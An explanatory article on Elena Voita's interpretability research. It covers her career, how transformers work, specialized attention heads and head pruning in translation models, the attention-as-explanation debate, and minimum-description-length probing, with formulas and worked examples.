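# Elena Voita's analyses of attention heads, probing and neurons in language models

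## Elena Voita's work and the parts of a language model it examines

Elena (Lena) Voita is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. She studies neural networks that translate or generate text, and tries to find out what they learn and what their different parts do. This kind of research is called interpretability. It exists because nobody writes the rules these networks follow. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the output is good, but doesn't give engineers an explanation of how the resulting system works.

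### Career, blog and course

Voita came to interpretability from machine translation. She spent four years at Yandex, the Russian search company. She first worked in the core of Yandex Search, according to the Yandex School of Data Analysis' profile *Elena Voita*. She was then a research scientist at Yandex Research for two and a half years, working alongside the Yandex Translate team, according to the biography for her 2021 talk *NMT Analysis*. Her PhD, under Ivan Titov and Rico Sennrich, overlapped with the research job for two years. Her homepage lists the University of Edinburgh for the degree, while Facebook Research, which awarded her a fellowship in 2020, listed the University of Amsterdam; she was a student at both. From November 2022 until 2024 she worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. Her homepage lists a sabbatical in 2025 and nothing later, and the newest papers on her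 publication list are from 2024.

Voita's blog has eight posts, dated from June 2019 to September 2023. Each presents a paper or a talk, usually with a short list of findings at the top. In the latest, *Neurons in LLMs* (2023), she remarks that language models get more exciting and harder to analyze as they grow, and argues for simple methods that run on a single graphics processor.

Voita's *NLP Course*, subtitled "For You", grew out of the classes she has taught at the Yandex School of Data Analysis since autumn 2018. Its lectures go from word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) through text classification and language modeling to attention and transfer learning, with notebooks for practice. Every lecture, even the one on embeddings, has a section on analysis and interpretability, which covers research on the internal workings of the method students have just learned. Voita justifies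 this partly by pointing out that the field's main conferences have had an area under that name since 2020, which she takes as confirmation that analysis is "an integral part of NLP". In exercises on "research thinking", students have to find the flaw in an approach, or think of why some change might help, before the page reveals possible answers and the published solutions. Other teachers have also used the material. For example, slides for a 2025 winter school at IIIT, an Indian technical institute, follow the lecture on attention.

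### Looking inside a model and looking at its output

In the text of a 2021 keynote, *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, Voita gives her fullest explanation of why she studies the internal workings of models. She starts with the older, statistical translation systems, in which people divided the task beforehand. One component kept the output fluent, another tied it to the source sentence, and engineers added features by hand. A neural system instead uses one undivided network, which learns to translate from a great many pairs of sentences. To find out how it does this, Voita looks inside it for the components of the older systems.

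Voita's first example is the English pronoun "it", which has several possible Russian translations depending on the gender of the noun it stands for. That noun may be in the previous sentence. In a 2018 study, Voita and her co-authors fed the previous sentence to a translation model through one extra attention layer, so all information from that sentence passed through a layer they could inspect. When "it" referred to a heart, the layer drew on the word "heart", and the pattern held generally. The model had learned to resolve pronouns although it was trained only to translate.

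Voita writes that neural networks are hard to understand fully and that a component with a recognizable job is "a consolation prize". She points out that the pronoun study had an advantage, because the researchers had built the model so that they knew where to look. An ordinary translation model has 48 attention heads in its encoder alone, and a large language model has far more parts than anyone could inspect, so researchers first have to find out which parts matter. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), which Voita co-wrote, addresses the same concern with software that shows a component's role only where it is important for the prediction at hand.

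Researchers can also study a model from the outside, by examining its output. In the abstract for *A Journey on Interpretability Methods in NLP*, a 2023 seminar at the Swedish research institute RISE, Voita compares this approach with looking inside the model and holds that the two "show the same process". Her evidence concerns how a translation model changes during training. From the inside, she and her co-authors measured how much of each prediction comes from the source sentence and how much from the words already generated, with the two shares adding up to 1. The source's share first falls, then climbs quickly, and then hardly changes. From the outside, they examined the model's translations at successive points in training. The model first repeats the most frequent word, then produces frequent phrases unrelated to the source. Next, its output becomes close to word-by-word translation,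 and quality scores rise fast. In the last stage, the word order becomes more natural for the target language, which barely affects the usual quality score.

The two measurements agree well on the first two stages, and because they work so differently, their agreement is better evidence than either would be alone. In the third stage, the internal measurement shows almost no change while the translations keep changing, so someone using only that measurement would have missed the stage. The abstract compares the model with human learners, who go from word-by-word translation to fluency. This comparison leaves out the first stage, in which the model produces the language's most common phrases regardless of what it has to translate, which few people do when they start learning a language.

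Two podcasts cover the same period. NLP Highlights' *Analyzing Information Flow In Transformers, With Elena Voita* (2019) is about the importance and removal of attention heads, and how a token's representation changes from layer to layer. The show notes for the January 2021 episode of Machine Learning Street Talk list understanding in NLP and "Where is the community going wrong?" among the topics, but don't include Voita's answers. No title in Voita's list of talks and podcasts concerns AI risk or governance.

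### One sentence through a transformer

All three papers study the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, or the vectors that transformers produce. Take the sentence "She opened the window." The model first splits it into tokens, here the four words and the full stop, though a rarer word might become two or three tokens. It then uses a table to look up each token's vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. These vectors don't encode word order. One remedy, explained in University of Edinburgh lecture slides, is to learn a separate vector for each position in the text and add it to the token's vector.

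From here on every token has its own running vector, which changes from layer to layer. AIhub's *Are sixteen heads really better than one* (2020) describes the typical layer: a set of attention heads, then a feed-forward network, with connections that carry the old vector forward and a normalization step that rescales it. If one leaves the normalization out, the arithmetic is short. *NEAT* (2025), a paper on tracing concepts to neurons, has it as

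$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^l + F_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $A$ is what the attention heads add and $F$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Its state at a given layer is the token's representation at that layer.

An attention head works out, for each token, how much to take from each of the tokens it has access to. It multiplies every token's vector by three matrices, which training has set, and so gets a query, a key and a value for each. To update "opened", the head compares the query of "opened" with the keys of all the tokens, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, give the standard formula for all the tokens at once. For a single token $i$ it comes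 to this:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

$q_i$ is the token's query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of a key. A function called softmax turns the scaled scores $s_{ij}$ into the weights $w_{ij}$, and $o_i$ is the resulting mix. As an invented example that ignores the full stop, suppose the scaled scores for "opened" are 0 for "She", 1 for "opened" itself, 0 for "the" and 3 for "window". Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81. About four fifths of the mix that this head adds to the stream of "opened" comes from "window", the object of the verb.

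A layer has several attention heads, each with its own matrices. The model concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and adding the results. A researcher can therefore study one head, or switch it off, and leave the others in place. Information can move from one token to another only through heads. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes a well-known circuit in these terms, with tokens entering the residual stream and heads moving information between streams.

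The feed-forward layer, by contrast, processes each token separately. A first matrix turns the vector for "opened" into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines models whose nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the first matrix gives −0.7 for a neuron, that neuron is off and contributes nothing. If it gives 2.3, the neuron is active, and the layer adds 2.3 times that neuron's row of the second matrix to the residual stream. The largest of these models has more than 35,000 neurons in a single layer.

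There is more reason to expect meaning in individual neurons than in individual coordinates of the residual stream. In principle, one could rotate all the vectors in the stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behavior, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. ReLU acts on neurons one at a time, so rotating their activations in the same way would generally change the model's behavior. This encourages features to line up with individual neurons, which is a reason to expect some of them to be readable, though any given one may not be.

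### Translation models and language models

The 2019 and 2023 papers study models that arrange these parts differently. The 2019 translation models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole source sentence at once, and every token in it can draw on every other, so "opened" could put most of its attention weight on a word further to the right. The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. After it has produced "Elle a ouvert", it uses one set of heads to draw on those three French words and another to draw on the encoder's finished representations of the English. The model therefore has attention within the encoder, within the decoder, and from decoder to encoder. Voita and her co-authors concentrated on attention within the encoder.

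The language models that Voita and her co-authors examined in 2023 are decoder-only models from OPT, a publicly available family, and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They work on a single text, with no source sentence, and predict the next token at each position. A token can therefore draw on itself and on earlier tokens but not on later ones, which would reveal the token to be predicted. With the invented scores from before, "opened" would get 0.27 of its mix from "She", 0.73 from itself and nothing from "window". At "the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, presumably a high one for "door" or "window" and a very low one for "of".

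The word "representation" covers different things in an encoder and in a decoder-only model. In the encoder, the vector for "opened" can remain a description of "opened" in its context, for the decoder to use. In a decoder-only model, the vector starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing a prediction of the next. Voita had compared the two cases before she worked on OPT. In a keynote on that comparison, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2020), she reported that language models gradually lose information about the past as they form predictions, while translation models refine their representations with context and process them less. A result about encoder heads may therefore not apply to a model like OPT, even though the heads in both compute the same formula.

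### Three questions

Voita and colleagues wrote the paper on attention heads while she was at Yandex. They ask how much translation quality depends on individual heads in the encoder, and whether the important heads have consistent functions that a person can name. They also ask which kind of attention is most affected by having few heads, and how many heads they can remove before the translations get noticeably worse.

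In 2020 Voita and Titov studied how to measure what a model's representations encode. Many researchers were already using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's frozen vectors. A probe's success can suggest that the vectors encode the property, but according to Voita's abstract on NLP with Friends' page *Lena Voita*, probes often fail to reflect differences between representations and can give different results under different settings. Voita and Titov looked for a measure that counts the effort of extracting the property as well as the final accuracy.

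In the neurons paper, from Voita's time at Meta, she and her colleagues study which inputs activate each feed-forward neuron in OPT and how the neuron's row of the second matrix then changes the residual stream. They compare the results across OPT models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

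## Attention heads with identifiable jobs

The encoder in each of the 2019 translation models has six layers with eight heads each, 48 in total. Voita and colleagues trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs per language from WMT, an annual translation competition that publishes its data. They trained another English-Russian model on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles. WMT is the harder task, and its sentences average 24 tokens, compared with 8 for the subtitles.

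### Confidence and relevance

To decide which heads to examine, they computed two numbers for each one. A head's confidence is the average of its largest attention weight:

$$\text{confidence}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, w^{h}_{ij}$$

Here $i$ runs over the $N$ tokens of a held-out set of sentences, and $j$ over all the tokens the head can attend to except the end-of-sentence symbol. A head that always put 0.81 of its weight on one token would have a confidence of 0.81, while one that spread its weight evenly over eight tokens would have a confidence of 0.125.

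Confidence describes only the weights, and a head could concentrate them on one token and still hardly affect the translation. Relevance is meant to capture the effect. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed for image classifiers. The calculation starts from the score of the token that the model ranks highest as the next word of the translation, and divides this score backward through the network among the numbers that produced it. Where a number $v$ is a weighted sum of inputs, each input $u$ receives this share of $v$'s relevance:

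$$\text{share}(u \to v) = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a sum whose relevance is 0.8, they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The relevance of an input used in several sums is the total of its shares from each, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A head's relevance is the total for the numbers in its output, divided by the total for all heads in its layer and averaged over every generation step. Because of that division, relevance can be used to rank heads within a layer but not to compare a head in layer 1 with one in layer 5. The rules also ignore the network's nonlinear functions, so the result is an approximation.

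In each layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the rest. These were mostly the confident heads. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

### Three roles

Voita and colleagues examined the attention weights of the most relevant heads and proposed three roles. A head is positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the token just before or just after. The positional heads were mostly the ones that scored highest on confidence and relevance, and each had a confidence above 0.8.

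The syntactic role needs a more careful test, because grammatically related words are often neighbors. A head that always attended to the previous token would find many adjectives from their nouns without following any grammar. The researchers therefore ran a parser, a program that works out grammatical relations, on held-out sentences. They counted how often each head's largest weight went from a word to its partner in a given relation. As a baseline, they took the score one would get by always choosing the most common relative position for that relation. A head counts as syntactic if its accuracy is "at least 10% higher" than this baseline. The results for English-Russian, in percent, were:

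| From → to | WMT: best head | WMT: baseline | OpenSubtitles: best head | OpenSubtitles: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb → subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| subject → verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| verb → object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| object → verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| noun → adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| adjective → noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| verb → adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| adverb → verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

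The evidence is strong for objects. On WMT, the best head finds a verb's object 78% of the time, compared with at most 41% for any fixed position. For noun to adjective, the best head scores 74% and the baseline 72%, so this head could be doing little more than attending to a neighboring word. Whether any adverb head qualifies depends on what "10% higher" means. The adverb-to-verb head on WMT, at 52% against 46%, qualifies if it means a tenth of the baseline, but no adverb head does if it means ten percentage points.

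The verb-to-subject score is much higher on subtitles than on WMT. About 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, against 47% in the subtitles, which contain more "I" and "you". Voita and colleagues suggest that the model therefore has to track the subject more closely in subtitles to choose the Russian verb ending, but they didn't test this explanation.

The third role belongs to the unconfident head in the first layer, whose largest weight tends to fall on the rarest word in the sentence. All four models have such a head. In subtitle sentences whose rarest token is outside the 500 most common, the largest weight fell on that token in 66% of cases and on one of the two rarest in 83%. In WMT sentences that meet the same condition, it fell on one of the two rarest in more than half of cases. The paper sets no threshold for this role. A random choice in an eight-token sentence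 would land on one of the two rarest tokens a quarter of the time, so the preference is real, but "attends to rare words" is a less exact description of this head than "attends to the previous token" is of a positional head.

### Removing heads by training

These measurements don't show whether the other heads do something vital that is harder to name. To find out, Voita and colleagues removed heads as part of training. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a gate $g_h$, a single number that is the same for every sentence. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it.

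Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of nonzero gates, called the $L_0$ norm, so adding this count as a penalty, the obvious way to close gates, doesn't work. Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how a small change in each of its numbers would affect the loss (the measure of error) and adjusting the number accordingly. Lowering a gate from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't change the count, which drops only when the gate reaches exactly 0, so the penalty provides no gradient for adjusting the gate.

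The solution comes from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (2017), which introduced a probability distribution called the Hard Concrete. Each gate becomes a random number, and training adjusts how likely it is to be zero. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the steps for drawing a gate:

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad g = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

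First, draw $u$ at random between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function turns the expression in brackets into a number $s$ between 0 and 1, which tends to be larger when $\alpha$ is larger. Then stretch the range so that it extends a little below 0 and above 1, from $\gamma$ to $\zeta$, and cut off whatever sticks out. With a stretch from −0.1 to 1.1, an $s$ of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and the gate is exactly 0. An $s$ of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and an $s$ of 0.95 becomes 1.04, which gives a gate of exactly 1. The probability that the gate is open at all follows from the formulas:

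$$P(g \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\log \alpha - \beta \log \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

This changes smoothly with $\alpha$, so gradient descent can work with it. Added up over all heads, it gives the expected number of open gates, which replaces the count in the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) points out that $\lambda$ controls the number of remaining heads only indirectly, so one can't directly choose to keep, say, ten heads.

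Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model, added the gates and continued training. Nearly every gate ended up almost certain to be open or almost certain to be closed, so they could use the result as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. When they pruned only the encoder, they froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the functions of the removed heads.

### How many heads translation needs

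They measured the damage in BLEU, the most common automatic score for translations, which compares the output with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU takes the proportion of the output's single words that also occur in the human translation, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four proportions in a geometric mean. It lowers the score if the output is too short. The original transformer, with eight heads per layer, scored almost 1 point higher than a model of the same size with one head per layer.

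On English-Russian WMT, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On subtitles, pruning the encoder to 4 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.25. That encoder has six layers, so at least two of them had no heads left and no longer moved any information between tokens.

BLEU can miss particular kinds of damage, though. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) replaced learned attention in the encoder with simple fixed patterns, based mostly on nearby positions. Translation quality stayed competitive and improved where training data was scarce, but tests suggested that such an encoder may be worse at distinguishing the senses of ambiguous words. Engineers may therefore be able to hand-code what positional heads do, but a good BLEU score doesn't prove that the other heads were useless.

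When all three kinds of attention had gates, pruning removed encoder heads first. The heads connecting decoder to encoder lasted longest, as expected, since the decoder can't see the source sentence without them. A WMT model pruned to 14 encoder heads, 31 decoder heads and 30 connecting heads scored 29.62, the same as the full model's 29.6. A model trained from scratch with the same arrangement of heads scored 29.47. The gap was wider with 8, 13 and 15 heads respectively, where the pruned model scored 29.06 and the one trained from scratch scored 28.56. Heads that a trained model can do without therefore seem to help during training.

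### From "pruned last" to "important"

According to the paper's title, specialized heads "do the heavy lifting". The main evidence is that when the researchers pruned a translation model trained on subtitles to 17 encoder heads, it still had heads for every role they had identified. They concluded that these roles are the most important.

The surviving roles are the ones a good small encoder needs. It is less clear whether the original encoder depended on them in the same way, because its parameters kept changing during pruning. Voita and colleagues observed that roles "drift" as the number of heads falls, with some positional heads also beginning to track grammatical relations. A head that is syntactic in the 17-head model may therefore not have been syntactic before pruning. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes the general objection that if the other heads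 change too much during retraining, the survivors can no longer be matched one-to-one with the original heads, so findings about the survivors may not hold for the originals.

The relevance scores partly reduce the force of the objection, since they come from the unpruned model and also tend to be higher for heads with recognizable roles. A more direct test is to switch off heads in the trained model and change nothing else. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), working at the same time, did this with a larger English-French model with 96 encoder heads. When they removed one head at a time, only 8 of the 96 made a statistically significant difference, and half of those removals improved the translations. They also removed heads in groups, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive. The translation model could lose about 20% of all its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, a model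 for classifying and analyzing text, about 40%, but performance fell sharply when more were removed.

The two papers' results for the encoder alone are almost directly comparable. With about a fifth of the encoder heads left, Michel, Levy and Neubig's model dropped from 36 BLEU to around 30, while Voita and colleagues' model lost only 0.15 BLEU with about the same fraction. The models and languages differ, but a gap this large suggests that retraining prevented much of the loss by letting the remaining heads and the feed-forward layers compensate for the removed heads. The small effect of removing single heads also needs careful interpretation, because if two heads do the same job, a model can lose either one with little effect but still need one of them.

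### Do attention weights explain anything?

In the same year, researchers were arguing over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts or answer questions. Most were recurrent networks (an older design that reads a text word by word) with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights show which words caused a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them greatly should change the prediction. Neither was reliably true. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but other weights that highlighted "was" gave practically the same prediction.

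In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in most cases neither changed the decision. They described attention as only a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without any model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. The new weights also carried less information. A simpler classifier of movie reviews scored 0.70 when guided by them, against 0.91 with the original weights. Wiegreffe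 and Pinter distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model actually reached its output. The existence of alternative weights is a problem mainly for claims that an explanation is faithful. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, concluded that someone who wants to know which input words mattered should use methods designed to measure that.

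Pruning avoids part of this dispute. Removing a head takes away everything it adds to the residual stream, so a drop in BLEU is evidence that the head matters, however one interprets its attention weights. The evidence for the head's role is still those weights. A head may put 0.81 of its weight on "window" and copy very little from it, if the value vector for "window" is short. And if an object-finding head survives pruning, the model may have needed it for something other than finding objects.

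The more recent *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows how little attention weights can reveal. It examined why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In cases with strong pressure toward the forbidden word, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it.

### Heads in language models

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) extended head removal to OPT-66B, which has 4,608 heads in 64 layers and is the largest of the OPT models that Voita later studied. They ranked the heads with a score similar to Michel, Levy and Neubig's and removed them 10% at a time, without retraining. Average accuracy on 14 language tasks hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Removing whole feed-forward layers lowered accuracy much sooner, after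 about 20% of them were gone.

The tests of large models were less demanding than those of translation models, so the results don't show that large models have more heads to spare. Most of the 14 tasks ask the model to choose between a few given answers, which is easier for a pruned model than producing a whole translation. On two of the tasks, removing 70% of the heads raised accuracy when the prompt contained no examples. The ranking of heads was also specific to each task. When the researchers pruned 70% of the heads using the ranking from a reading-comprehension task, accuracy on two reasoning tasks fell sharply.

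Some of the important heads in OPT-66B were induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, so after "Mary Smith ... Mary" it raises the probability of "Smith". This role suits a model that continues a text, and none of the three roles in the translation encoder corresponds to it.

Voita returned to the older roles five years after the first paper. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the final representation behind a prediction and trace it back through the model, keeping only the connections that contributed more than a set threshold. Each representation $y$ is a sum of vectors $z_1 + \dots + z_m$, one for each thing added to it. They measure how close each vector is to the sum:

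$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each vector's proximity by the total gives its importance. If $y$ is (3, 1), made up of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the proximities are 3 and 1 and the importances are 0.75 and 0.25. Ferrando and Voita split each head's output by source token in the same way, so a head's role depends on what it contributes rather than on its attention weights alone. This directly addresses the problem of short value vectors.

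The procedure needs one run of the model. The usual alternative, activation patching, replaces internal values one at a time with values from a contrasting sentence, which someone has to write. On a batch of 50 examples of one task, Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds, while an automated form of patching took 8 minutes.

They defined a previous-token head as one that gets more than half of its influence from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Llama 2-7B, a language model from Meta, has several, and nearly all are by far the most important heads in their layers. This agrees with the 2019 result, which came from a different kind of model and a weaker measure. They also found important heads that join the pieces of a split word. They didn't repeat the test for grammatical relations, so there is less evidence for syntactic heads in language models than for positional ones.

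Ferrando and Voita found that some of the heads that matter most for addition are among the least important on general web text. Someone pruning Llama 2 by its average performance on such text might remove these heads and not notice the damage until the model had to add. Tufanov and colleagues describe specialized heads as "dormant" outside the cases where they work. Their LM Transparency Tool builds on Ferrando and Voita's method and displays each head's contributions next to its attention weights. They tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

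Later work also combines pruning with naming the roles of heads. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) pruned a language model down to the parts it needs to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom met for lunch, and Tom handed the menu to", where the answer is the name that isn't repeated, "Anna". Most of the surviving heads in the late layers attended to the correct name, and others to the repeated one. The paper assigns a role to a head only after also checking whether the head raises or lowers the probability of the name. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) finds that heads in the higher layers of large language models are typically less important. It attributes this to the tokens' representations becoming so similar in those layers that attention is nearly uniform.

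A measure similar to confidence has also reappeared in models that process images along with text. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) ranks heads by how much their attention scores vary, and uses the top ones to decide which parts of an image the model can drop. Such a ranking may miss important heads, since the 2019 rare-word head was the most relevant in its layer but would have ranked low on confidence.

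## Measuring what a representation encodes by description length

Attention heads bring information from other tokens into a token's vector, and researchers usually train a probe to find out what the vector then contains. By 2019, two kinds of check had cast doubt on the assumption that a representation encodes whatever a probe can accurately predict from it.

### When high accuracy means little

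In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "window", for example, might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn this "control task" only by memorizing each word's tag. They trained the probes on vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and recommend probes that are selective as well as accurate.

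The other check uses untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained recurrent networks with one whose weights were random. Probes on the untrained network scored only 3 percentage points below those on the best trained one for part of speech, and 8 points below for supertags, which describe in detail how a word combines with its neighbors. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were recognizing the neighboring words and memorizing which tags go with which combinations. Neighboring words were indeed easier to predict from the untrained network's vectors than from any trained network's.

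In both studies, restricting the probe made the expected differences appear. With 1% of the probe's training data, the untrained network did worse than every trained one. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, Hewitt and Liang's probe still scored 97.2% on real tags but only 80.6% on random ones. In a blog post, Voita (2020) objects that someone who tunes a probe to do badly on one control task can't know whether the same settings are reasonable for other tasks.

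Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new shortcuts. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes, on two language models, did better than their controls.

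### Labels as a message

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a count of bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and wants to send them to Bob. With $K$ possible labels and no compression, this takes $n \log_2 K$ bits, or 2 bits per label if there are four classes. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives each label a probability, Alice can use short codes for the likely labels. The total is then

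$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A label takes 2 bits to encode if the probe gave it a probability of 0.25, 1 bit if the probability was 0.5, and about 0.01 bits if it was 0.99. The sum of these code lengths over all the labels is the cross-entropy, the loss that researchers minimize when they train a classifier.

The representations limit how much Alice can save. Let $H(y)$ be the average number of bits per label for someone who knows only how common each label is, and $H(y \mid x)$ the average that remains after the best possible use of the representation. For any code with an expected length of $L(y \mid x)$ bits per label,

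$$H(y) - \mathbb{E}[L(y \mid x)] \le H(y) - H(y \mid x) = I(y; x)$$

The quantity on the right is the mutual information between labels and representations.

So far the calculation assumes that Bob already has the trained probe. If he doesn't, Alice also has to convey what the probe has learned, which takes many bits if the probe has memorized thousands of arbitrary labels. Voita and Titov count these bits in two ways.

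The variational code counts the cost of the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a probability distribution $\alpha$ over the weights $\theta$. Training then produces another distribution, $\beta$, instead of a single value for each weight:

$$L^{\text{var}}_\beta = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

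The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$ and gives the number of bits needed to send the weights. A weight that can vary widely without spoiling the predictions takes few bits, because Alice can send it with low precision. The second term is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels. Training minimizes the sum, so a weight stays precise only if the precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the weights. Voita and Titov chose an $\alpha$ that encourages training to remove whole neurons from the probe, which also lets them see how big a probe each task needs.

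With the online code, Alice never sends any weights. The two agree on an untrained probe, a random seed and a training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels uncompressed, and both of them train the probe on it and so end up with identical copies. Alice uses this probe to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})$$

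Here $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. As an invented example, take 1,000 labels in four classes, which would need 2,000 bits uncompressed:

| Block | Bits per label, learned quickly | Total | Bits per label, learned slowly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first 100 labels | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
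| next 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| next 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.8 | 360 |
| last 600 | 0.25 | 150 | 1.5 | 900 |
| all 1,000 | | 550 | | 1,660 |

The codelength can also be split into a part for the data and a part for the model. If a probe trained on all 1,000 quickly learned labels could encode them in 200 bits, the other 350 bits would be the model part, the bits needed to learn the labels. Voita and Titov point out that earlier researchers had been accounting for the model part indirectly when they shrank the probe or its training data.

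### Part-of-speech tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations, using about 950,000 words to train the probes. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. ELMo's layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while layers 1 and 2 add context. Codelengths are in thousands of bits (kbits):

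| | Accuracy: real / control | Variational code: real / control | Online code: real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because the vector identifies the word and the word determines its control tag, whereas the real tag can depend on the sentence ("love" may be a noun or a verb). The control tags still have longer codes, since memorizing an arbitrary tag for every word takes a complicated probe or a lot of data. Voita and Titov describe the control codes as at least twice as long as the real ones. At layer 0 the ratio is only about 1.6 or 1.7, depending on the code, but at layer 1 it is more than 5.

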